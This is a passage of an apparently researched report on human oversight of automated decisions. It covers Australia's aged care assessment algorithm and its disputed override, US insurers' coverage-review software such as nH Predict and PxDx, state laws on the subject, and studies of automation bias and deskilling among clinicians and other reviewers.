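Of the 224 requests that ended in a decision for or against the applicant, 59% succeeded. This is not the tool's overall error rate, because people who ask for a review probably have better grounds than those who don't, and publicity may have encouraged more of them to try. But many errors may also go unreviewed, because a frail person has to notice the mistake, understand it and write to the department within four weeks. Some of the 102 requests without legal standing may have come from relatives who had never registered as supporters.

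It is also unclear what a successful review can correct. If the Rules bind the department's reviewers as they bind delegates, a reviewer can fix a wrong answer in the questionnaire but cannot find that correct answers produced the wrong level. An advocate quoted by Aged Care Insite argued that older people should not have to prove an assessment wrong and the system should find and correct its own problems.

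Ageing Australia, the industry body for providers, says in Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* that it has more than 150 cases of incorrect outcomes. Its members are paid from aged care funding, so they have an interest in higher funding levels, and the cases alone cannot show how common incorrect outcomes are.

The clearest failures involve motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within a few years. According to Liao, the tool repeatedly failed to identify rapidly deteriorating people as urgent cases. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) says the system is harming people with the disease. On 3 June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority pathway, which is hard to reconcile with Rae's position that the tool works as intended.

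The department has attributed wrong results to the people who enter the answers. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the independent MP Monique Ryan says this "missed the point". Assessors' mistakes must cause some of the wrong results. But Palliative Care Australia points out that the tool does not specifically assess palliative care needs, and assessors cannot answer questions the tool does not include. Blaming them for such a result would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

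Nobody has measured how often the tool gets the level wrong. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* says that no studies show how well these combined assessments predict the services people later need, or what happens to them. It adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. Some errors might cancel out, which is another reason to measure the total. To do this, independent clinicians could assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the tool's result.

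### What the Senate could and could not do

Parliament was the first forum to demand an account. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Ryan asked Rae in the House of Representatives in February 2026 whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". The phrase alludes to Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. In a radio interview, Rae did not directly answer whether a human could override the tool, saying that "an algorithm is just a process".

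Officials were more forthcoming in the Senate, where committees can question them at length. In June they said there had been no audit of the algorithm and no consultation on its final version, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. At another hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not change the result, and was told they were there to run the tool. Senators also learned when the government had removed the override, but the reasons are harder to obtain because cabinet discussions of a budget are confidential in Australia.

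On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party voting against it. Anne Ruston of the opposition Liberal Party introduced it, and the Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. Under the bill, assessors could change the tool's result if it was wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm's result was wrong would have a right to a new assessment.

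The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. According to the campaign petition, the government is blocking it there. The petition is partisan, but a Senate committee was still asking for the same legal change in November, which suggests the bill had not passed.

The vote had some effect anyway. On the morning the bill passed, Rae promised a way to escalate disputed cases. Ruston said the government had spent months saying this couldn't be done. In August the Senate called on the government to abolish the tool, though a motion of this kind does not bind the government. The motion, printed in Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), describes the tool as "systematically under-assessing" older people's needs. No one has established that much.

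### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the tool in April 2026. The inquiry's scope at first seemed narrow. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that it covered complaints about the system but not the algorithm itself, and MND Australia feared that it would miss the central problem. The Australian Human Rights Commission, by contrast, welcomed the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), but insisted on human oversight, transparency and review.

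The Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce results, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". It also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

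An official in the department anticipated part of this in an email of 19 October 2025, less than two weeks before staff lost the override. The official discussed a "Rec 17.1", which appears to be the first of these recommendations. The official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", and also noted that the Rules left out the regression equations. This does not really contradict the Ombudsman, because only people inside the department could read the algorithm. The department published information about it on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the email and 20 days before the Ombudsman reported. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts would be able to reproduce a result from the information.

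In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department cites 22,000 trial assessments, while Liao reports, from evidence given to the Senate, that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. These accounts are consistent because the trial tested the questions and supplied data, but did not test the final algorithm under the new law.

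The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, so MND Australia's fear partly came true. The Ombudsman can say that the department ran the system unreasonably, but not how many people it harmed.

The main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The Ombudsman could not compel it to do more, and Bovens's remedy of reporting to parliament offered little help, because one chamber had already acted and the government controlled the other. In November a Senate committee's interim report again called for immediate legislation (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The committee found that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people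 into hospitals and residential homes too early. If so, some of the money saved on home care is spent on more expensive care instead. Yesil warns that an override would leave the faulty scoring in place and help only those whose assessors noticed the fault.

### Changes short of an override

The government has made smaller changes. Delegates can now return an assessment that contains errors, and assessors can edit their answers after seeing the result. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the new escalation pathway for complex cases "a sensible approach", but wanted clearer routes of appeal. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes an expert who thinks the editing creates inefficiency and avoids the deeper questions about the tool.

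Editing answers could also make the assessment records less reliable. An assessor who believes that a client needs level 5 may be tempted to change the answers until the tool assigns that level. The client would get the right support, but the file would overstate how sick the client is, and the department's monitoring would show no disagreement between the assessor and the tool. An override would record the disagreement and the reason for it, both of which would be useful for improving the tool.

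The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027. In July, Rae proposed that a delegate could escalate a case to the System Governor, who would have discretion over the result. An identifiable person would then have real power over the outcome again. But the System Governor is the Secretary of the health department, so the head of the organisation that runs the tool and pays for the care would decide when the tool had failed. An older person would also depend on the delegate to escalate the case.

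The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, which it expects to publish and table in Parliament in the first half of 2027. By then the tool will have been setting levels without an override for more than a year. So far the government has lost votes in the Senate and had to make concessions, but no forum appears to have penalised any minister or official. People the tool has under-assessed are already affected. The person who wrote the campaign petition has a partner with a brain tumour, whom the old system put at level 3 of four and the algorithm put at level 3 of eight. They live on a pension of A$900 a fortnight and cannot make up the difference, so the partner goes without the physiotherapy that had kept them walking.

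## When human review may be a formality: health insurers in the United States

Australia's aged care assessors cannot change the algorithm's result, and the government openly defends that rule. American health insurers describe their arrangements differently. HealthPayerIntelligence reports that Humana, for example, responded to a lawsuit over its use of AI by saying that it keeps a "human in the loop" and that only physicians refuse coverage. A court or regulator can question a doctor who really weighs each refusal, but the paperwork may look the same if the doctor merely signs what the software produced.

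Human review can be nominal if the reviewer lacks any one of the time, information, authority or reason to disagree with the software. A doctor with an hour for each file and full power to approve it will still approve few requests if her manager treats every approval as a failure. Australia's assessment delegates lack authority. The American disputes are mostly about whether reviewers have enough time and reason to disagree, and a lack of either is harder for outsiders to see because no published rule imposes it. Even a reviewer who has all four may follow the software out of habit, a tendency known as automation bias.

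A decision that a doctor reviewed only nominally can be harder to challenge than an openly automatic one, because the signature suggests that somebody checked it. The doctor who signed can also become a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

### Where software enters coverage review

Insurers check whether care is medically necessary at three points. Before treatment, a doctor may have to ask the insurer for permission, which is called prior authorisation. During a long stay in a hospital or nursing facility, the insurer periodically decides whether to keep paying. After treatment, it decides whether to pay the bill. A wrong refusal before treatment can leave a patient untreated, one during a stay can force them to leave the facility too soon, and one after treatment leaves the patient or their doctor to bear the cost.

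Software can predict how long a patient will need care, and the insurer can use that prediction to set a date for reviewing the case again. It can compare the codes on a claim with a list of approved combinations. It can also approve simple requests and flag others for refusal. A person may still make every refusal, but the software determines which cases that person sees and often what they see first.

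### nH Predict and the length of a stay

nH Predict belongs to the group that predicts. It comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. The tool compares a patient who has left hospital with similar patients in a database of six million, using diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It then estimates how much further care the patient will need.

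Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022 and went to a nursing facility for physical therapy. In July UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, saying he could safely leave. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reports that the family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for more than 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the company refused again after 40 days.

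The two men's estates sued in November 2023, and other patients have since joined them. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal. The suit cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which, according to Healthcare Finance News, found that the company had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) adds that the target dates from 2023 and appears in naviHealth's internal documents. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against insurers' practices.

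If the goal applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would have left staff less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to the average across patients, staff could have offset a long stay with a short one. Either way, an employee who thought a patient needed more time would have had a personal reason not to say so.

### The company's account

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. The company's fullest description of the process is in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, do not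 rely on nH Predict. The tool helps families and facilities plan for discharge. Coordinators also use it to help set the date of the next review, though they have the final say on the schedule.

Even if all of this is true, nH Predict could still affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients have recovered equally well by day 16, but the tool predicts a 16-day stay for one and a 24-day stay for the other. The coordinator reviews the first on day 16 and sends the case to a physician, who correctly finds that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. The second patient stays eight more days. The physician never saw either prediction, and nothing improper has happened, since the insurer has to review patients on some date. The company stresses the physician's independence, but that doesn't establish how much the tool influenced the outcome, because the coordinators choose when to review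 patients and which cases to send on. The alleged 1% target would have mattered most in those choices.

### What the 90% figure measures

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) says the defendants know the AI model "has a 90% error rate". The figure comes from appeals. The plaintiffs say that more than 90% of the patients who appealed against a refusal won, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

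At those rates, about 200 patients would appeal out of every 100,000 refused, and 180 of them would win. Nobody would re-examine the other 99,800 refusals, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could in principle be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The true figure is probably well below 90%, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as in the Australian reviews. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor sends in a document that was missing the first time.

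The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that reach the last stages of appeal so that no case ever gets to court. If so, some of the reversals were made to avoid a hearing and are little evidence that the refusal was wrong, which weakens the figure further.

Potter reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. A very high reversal rate is therefore normal in this market, so a rate of 90% is weak evidence against one particular tool. The market-wide figures are still troubling, because they imply that insurers overturned at least 300,000 of their own refusals that year.

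### Where the case stands

In February 2025 a federal judge let a small part of the suit go ahead. Patients normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) excused them because, if their allegations were true, nobody could complete the process. A patient who won an appeal would soon receive another refusal, as Tetzloff allegedly did. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and did not rule on whether they were.

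The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law. The other two rest on the insurance contract, in which the company promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. The court therefore has to decide only whether those staff and physicians actually decided Lokken's case, not whether he needed more therapy.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) required the company to hand over much of the evidence that would show this. The evidence includes the tool's design goals, the savings the company expected on this kind of care, the work of its internal AI Review Board, and pay, performance and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors. The company may withhold the source code, data and rules. That seems sensible, because reviewing the code would not show whether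 a nurse feared for her job.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the rate at which UnitedHealthcare denied post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealthcare began using both together, the increase could have come from new staff or stricter policies as well as from the software. The magistrate judge postponed the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

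Lokken and Tetzloff both died before the suit began. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance because they paid for human review and didn't get it. In August 2026 the company asked to add a defence under the "filed-rate" doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted. The plaintiffs reply that the company has known about the overpayment theory of damages since 2023 and raised the defence too late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). No court has yet found that nH Predict denied anybody care.

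### PxDx and a second per claim

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a much simpler system, and the dispute over it is mainly about how long doctors spend on each claim. The software checks whether the test or procedure on a claim matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours.

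Patients in California sued a few months later. Potter writes that, according to their complaint, the system let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second, and that Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026.

Cigna has replied that PxDx is not AI and only matches codes to pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also says that nobody goes without care because of the review, since it happens after treatment. This is partly right. A patient unexpectedly billed for a test is better off than one whose nursing care has stopped, but may well skip the test next time.

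A doctor's review is useful for the patient who needed a test even though their diagnosis isn't on the policy's list, and nobody can spot that patient in 1.2 seconds. The best defence of such speed is that a longer look would often change nothing, because the policy covers the test only for certain diagnoses and the patient has none of them. But a doctor who only applies that rule isn't exercising medical judgement, and Cigna could have cited the rule instead of a doctor's review when it refused the claim. Unlike the 90% figure, the 1.2-second figure would be close to proof of nominal review if the records are accurate.

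### Medicare's WISeR trial

WISeR, the trial in which Keith Magnuson's injection was refused, brought software-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare, which had seldom required prior approval. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, requests began on 5 January 2026, for treatment from 15 January.

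According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS thinks that paying the contractors a share of the savings will not lead them to refuse too often. CMS reasons that they have an incentive to get each decision right the first time and explain it clearly, because it monitors refusals and cuts payments to contractors whose work is deficient.

Whether that works depends on the contractor's share of savings, how often CMS checks refusals, and how much it deducts for wrong ones. Suppose a contractor that keeps 10% of savings earns $100 by wrongly refusing a $1,000 injection that nobody requests again. If CMS checks one refusal in 20, it would have to deduct more than $2,000 for each wrong refusal it finds to make wrong refusals unprofitable. Outsiders can't easily replace these invented figures with real ones. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports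 that neither CMS nor Humata, one of the contractors, would disclose the logic of Humata's algorithm or the financial terms it had negotiated.

The clinician who must review each refusal works for the contractor, which spends staff time on a careful review and earns nothing if it ends in approval. The clinician's signature is therefore weaker evidence of a careful review than that of a reviewer whose employer has no stake in the decision, though this does not show that the clinicians are careless.

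The results reported so far mostly concern delay. In April 2026, the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, published figures from the University of Washington's medical system. Before WISeR, the medical system got answers within one day for urgent requests and three days for others. Under WISeR, both took 15 to 20 days on average, and almost 100 patients were waiting for epidural steroid injections. Cantwell opposes the trial, and the figures come from only one hospital system, but they fit the long waits doctors elsewhere in the state have reported.

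The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial and has released about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints. EFF says the records show widespread delays and refusals, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. Complaints can establish that these things happened, but not how often or how many refusals were wrong.

The savings may be small in the first year, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, because the treatments covered make up little of Medicare's spending. Most of the spending on these treatments goes on skin substitutes, which are coverings for wounds that heal badly, and spending on them has grown mainly because their prices have risen. Prior authorisation can prevent unnecessary use of skin substitutes, but it doesn't lower their prices.

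### What state laws ask of the clinician

States began legislating in earnest on AI in coverage decisions with California's SB 1120, passed in 2024. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, which counted four more states with new laws or restrictions between April and July 2026. Most of these measures let insurers use AI to speed up the work but not to make the final decision that care is unnecessary.

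| State law | In force | What a refusal requires |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A physician or other competent licensed professional decides, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent medical judgement |
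| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | A qualified person first carries out a review involving a clinical peer, whose judgement AI may not supersede |

As written, all four require more than a signature. They give the clinician authority, which Australia's delegates lack. California also specifies what information the clinician must consider, forbids software from delaying care as well as refusing it, and bars the tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients. An insurer there could not end a stay just because similar patients had usually gone home by then. California's law applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program isn't AI, as Cigna does about PxDx. Arizona's requirement of individual review seems to rule out refusing claims in batches.

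The laws do much less about time and reasons. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a review, limits how many cases a doctor may take in a day, or forbids insurers from judging staff by how closely they follow a prediction. Suppose a medical director in Arizona opens 400 files in an eight-hour day, spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and refuses them all. She has reviewed every case individually, and she may sincerely say that she used her own judgement. A regulator could test that claim only by checking how long she had each file open and how often she disagreed with the software. California and Texas let their regulators inspect insurers' use of these tools, which makes such a test possible but doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out.

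Patients may not know to ask for one either. Georgia's law does not require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they used AI. The Federation of American Scientists uses an invented patient to illustrate a typical problem. She is a wheelchair user whose refusal letter says only that her condition "does not meet medical necessity", so she cannot tell whether a doctor considered her case, or for how long.

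### Employer health plans and Oliva's proposal

State laws also leave out many patients. Most Americans under 65 get health insurance through an employer, and the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most of those plans. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" them. States can still regulate insurers that sell coverage to employers, but not self-insured employers, which pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. More than six in ten workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans.

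ERISA also limits patients whose plans wrongly refuse treatment to suing for the treatment or its cost, and sometimes for legal fees, but not for the injury that followed. Ruby Calad, one of the patients in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), left hospital after surgery because a Cigna nurse decided she did not need to stay longer. She developed complications and had to return. She sued for damages under a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that ERISA overrode her claim.

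This weakens the insurer's own incentive to make human review more than a formality. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to cover 100 treatments costing $20,000 each, and five patients sue and win. The insurer pays $100,000 for their treatments, plus perhaps some legal fees, and keeps the $1.9 million it would have spent on the other 95 patients, no matter how badly they fare.

In an article posted in May 2026, the law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes a way around ERISA. Monahan (2026) reviews the article favourably in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. Under Oliva's proposal, states would regulate coverage software as a product, much as the federal government regulates high-risk medical devices. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before selling it, monitor it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. Patients could sue vendors that broke the rules. Specialised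 state offices, with staff including data scientists and civil rights lawyers, would enforce the rules. Oliva argues that such a law would not regulate employers' health plans, just as a safety standard for hospital beds doesn't, because the duties fall on the vendor.

Oliva concedes that the courts might disagree. Even then, she argues, the law would reach every other kind of plan, including Medicare Advantage, and miss only self-insured employers' plans. Monahan calls this a meaningful improvement, and it would be, but the law would miss most people with employer coverage. The claim about Medicare Advantage may also be optimistic, since the judge in the Lokken case read Medicare's override of state law broadly enough to dismiss five of the seven claims.

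Oliva's plan would do more about bad software than about bad management. Even if a tool predicted the average stay perfectly and passed its validation, an insurer could still discipline nurses whose patients need longer than average.

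## What human oversight requires and how well people do it

Laws that require a clinician to review every refusal are based on the assumption that a competent person, given time and the freedom to decide, will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption in clinics, laboratories and online experiments. It holds for some tasks and fails badly for others, which seems to depend largely on how hard the software's answer is to check.

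### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A working stop button gives this power, as does the freedom to disregard a recommendation, but the right to raise objections with a manager who ignores them all does not. Australia's assessment delegates have little causal power.

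Epistemic access means that the person overseeing a system knows enough to recognize that something is going wrong and to see what would prevent it. A nurse checking a list that ranks frail people for heatwave visits needs to know that the woman at the bottom lives alone on the top floor, but she doesn't need to understand the formula.

Self-control means the person can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this ability away, as can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

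An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. As an example of someone who lacks them, Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. A more likely case is an insurance reviewer whose manager treats every approval as a failure.

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is morally responsible for preventing a harm if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An insurer that gives a doctor 72 seconds for each file therefore weakens its case for blaming her when she misses something, though she may still be to blame for agreeing to work that way. People's sense of their own responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable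 than those who had a choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions program need different kinds of oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by its results, calling it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The minimum standard is that people take over when the system fails. A stricter one is that they spot and correct its errors, and the strictest is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

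### Approving, monitoring and commanding

How easily an overseer can meet the four conditions depends on when she steps in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three positions, each with its own weakness. The heatwave examples here are invented.

| Position | What the person does | In the heatwave ranking | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision before it takes effect | A nurse confirms or changes every rank | Slow, and becomes rubber-stamping at high volume |
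| On the loop | Watches the system run and intervenes when something looks wrong | A nurse watches the list and moves people up | Attention fades |
| Over the loop | Sets the aims and reviews overall results | The director compares deaths by district | Notices harm to individuals late |

A person over the loop may also have the power to decide whether to use the system at all, which is often called "human-in-command". The three positions can be combined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that a person approve individual decisions when the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable.

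Having a person approve each decision uses up the time the software was supposed to save. If a clinician takes 12 minutes to decide a request unaided, and perhaps ten to read the same file and check the software's decision properly, the software saves two minutes. Her employer can save more time only if she reads less of the file. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that general-purpose AI makes this problem worse. A narrow tool leaves the person the separate job of deciding whether the output makes sense in its wider context. A general-purpose model that reads the file and drafts the decision has already done the person's analysis, and she can check it only by doing the analysis again.

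Monitoring saves more time, and organisations may prefer it for AI agents, which can take hundreds of steps on one task. However, Sterz and colleagues note that people reasonably turn to other work when a system rarely fails, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness". If an agent makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 actions, someone who checks 200 actions a day will come across one mistake per five-day working week on average. If the agent erred a tenth as often, that person would see one every ten weeks and get far less practice at recognising them. The research behind this idea concerns older kinds of automation, so it may not apply exactly to people who supervise AI agents.

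### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six written cases and could consult a chatbot. One group received error-free suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the cases, and that group reasoned significantly less well. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the chatbot was ChatGPT, and about 70% of the participants consulted it.

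The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether doctors would do better with no advice than with advice that is wrong half the time. It also had no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

An earlier experiment with mammograms, by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how large the effect can be. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real screening software is wrong much less often, and these readings did not affect any patient's care. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions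 can mislead even experts, but not how often this happens in practice.

Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small, but the same thing could happen with software that flags patients for home visits, because a nurse who works through the flagged names has nothing to remind her of the people the software left out.

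This weakness may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing the software with a senior colleague might not help much, although it would prevent the same mistake from being repeated at every hospital that bought the program.

Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted some real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the chatbot. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. The result counts against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike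 if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or already agreed with it. Researchers also could not ethically plant errors in real patients' care to test whether doctors would catch them.

### A biased adviser in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment in 2023 on whether people correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

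About a third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" one used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

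Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not show this preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Participants often overrode the systems' advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants resisted both systems about equally, so their resistance gave no particular protection against the biased one. Some overrides also served participants' own preferences, as Germans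 tended to favour Germans and Italians tended to favour Italians.

The participants may also have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. They had no financial incentive to be fair, and the generic system was more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 92% compared with 85% for the fair one. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

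People deferred much more in an experiment at the University of Washington. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates by race. TechRepublic reported the result under the headline *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. One likely reason for the difference is that the qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no evidence against the recommendation and lost nothing by following it. Reviewers of borderline requests for care may often be in the same position.

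### Losing the skill to check

An overseer also has to stay good at the work the software does. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, suggests that this skill can fade quickly. Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during bowel examinations. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. If the software caused the decline, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

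The study was not a randomised trial, and the mix of patients may have changed. For example, doctors may have kept the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate among everyone else. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, using the software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the software might therefore still find more adenomas overall, but its doctors could become worse at finding those the software misses.

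Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, distinguish this loss of skill from "never-skilling", in which trainees who always work with AI never develop the skill. They concede that the evidence for both is early and comes largely from conceptual arguments, simulations and one-off observations. Similar losses are plausible in health administration. If Australia's assessors go several years without the power to override, some may be out of practice at judging the level of support when they get it back.

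### When the person makes the result worse

Sometimes software does better without a human overseer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases. Doctors who could use the AI model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who could use it.

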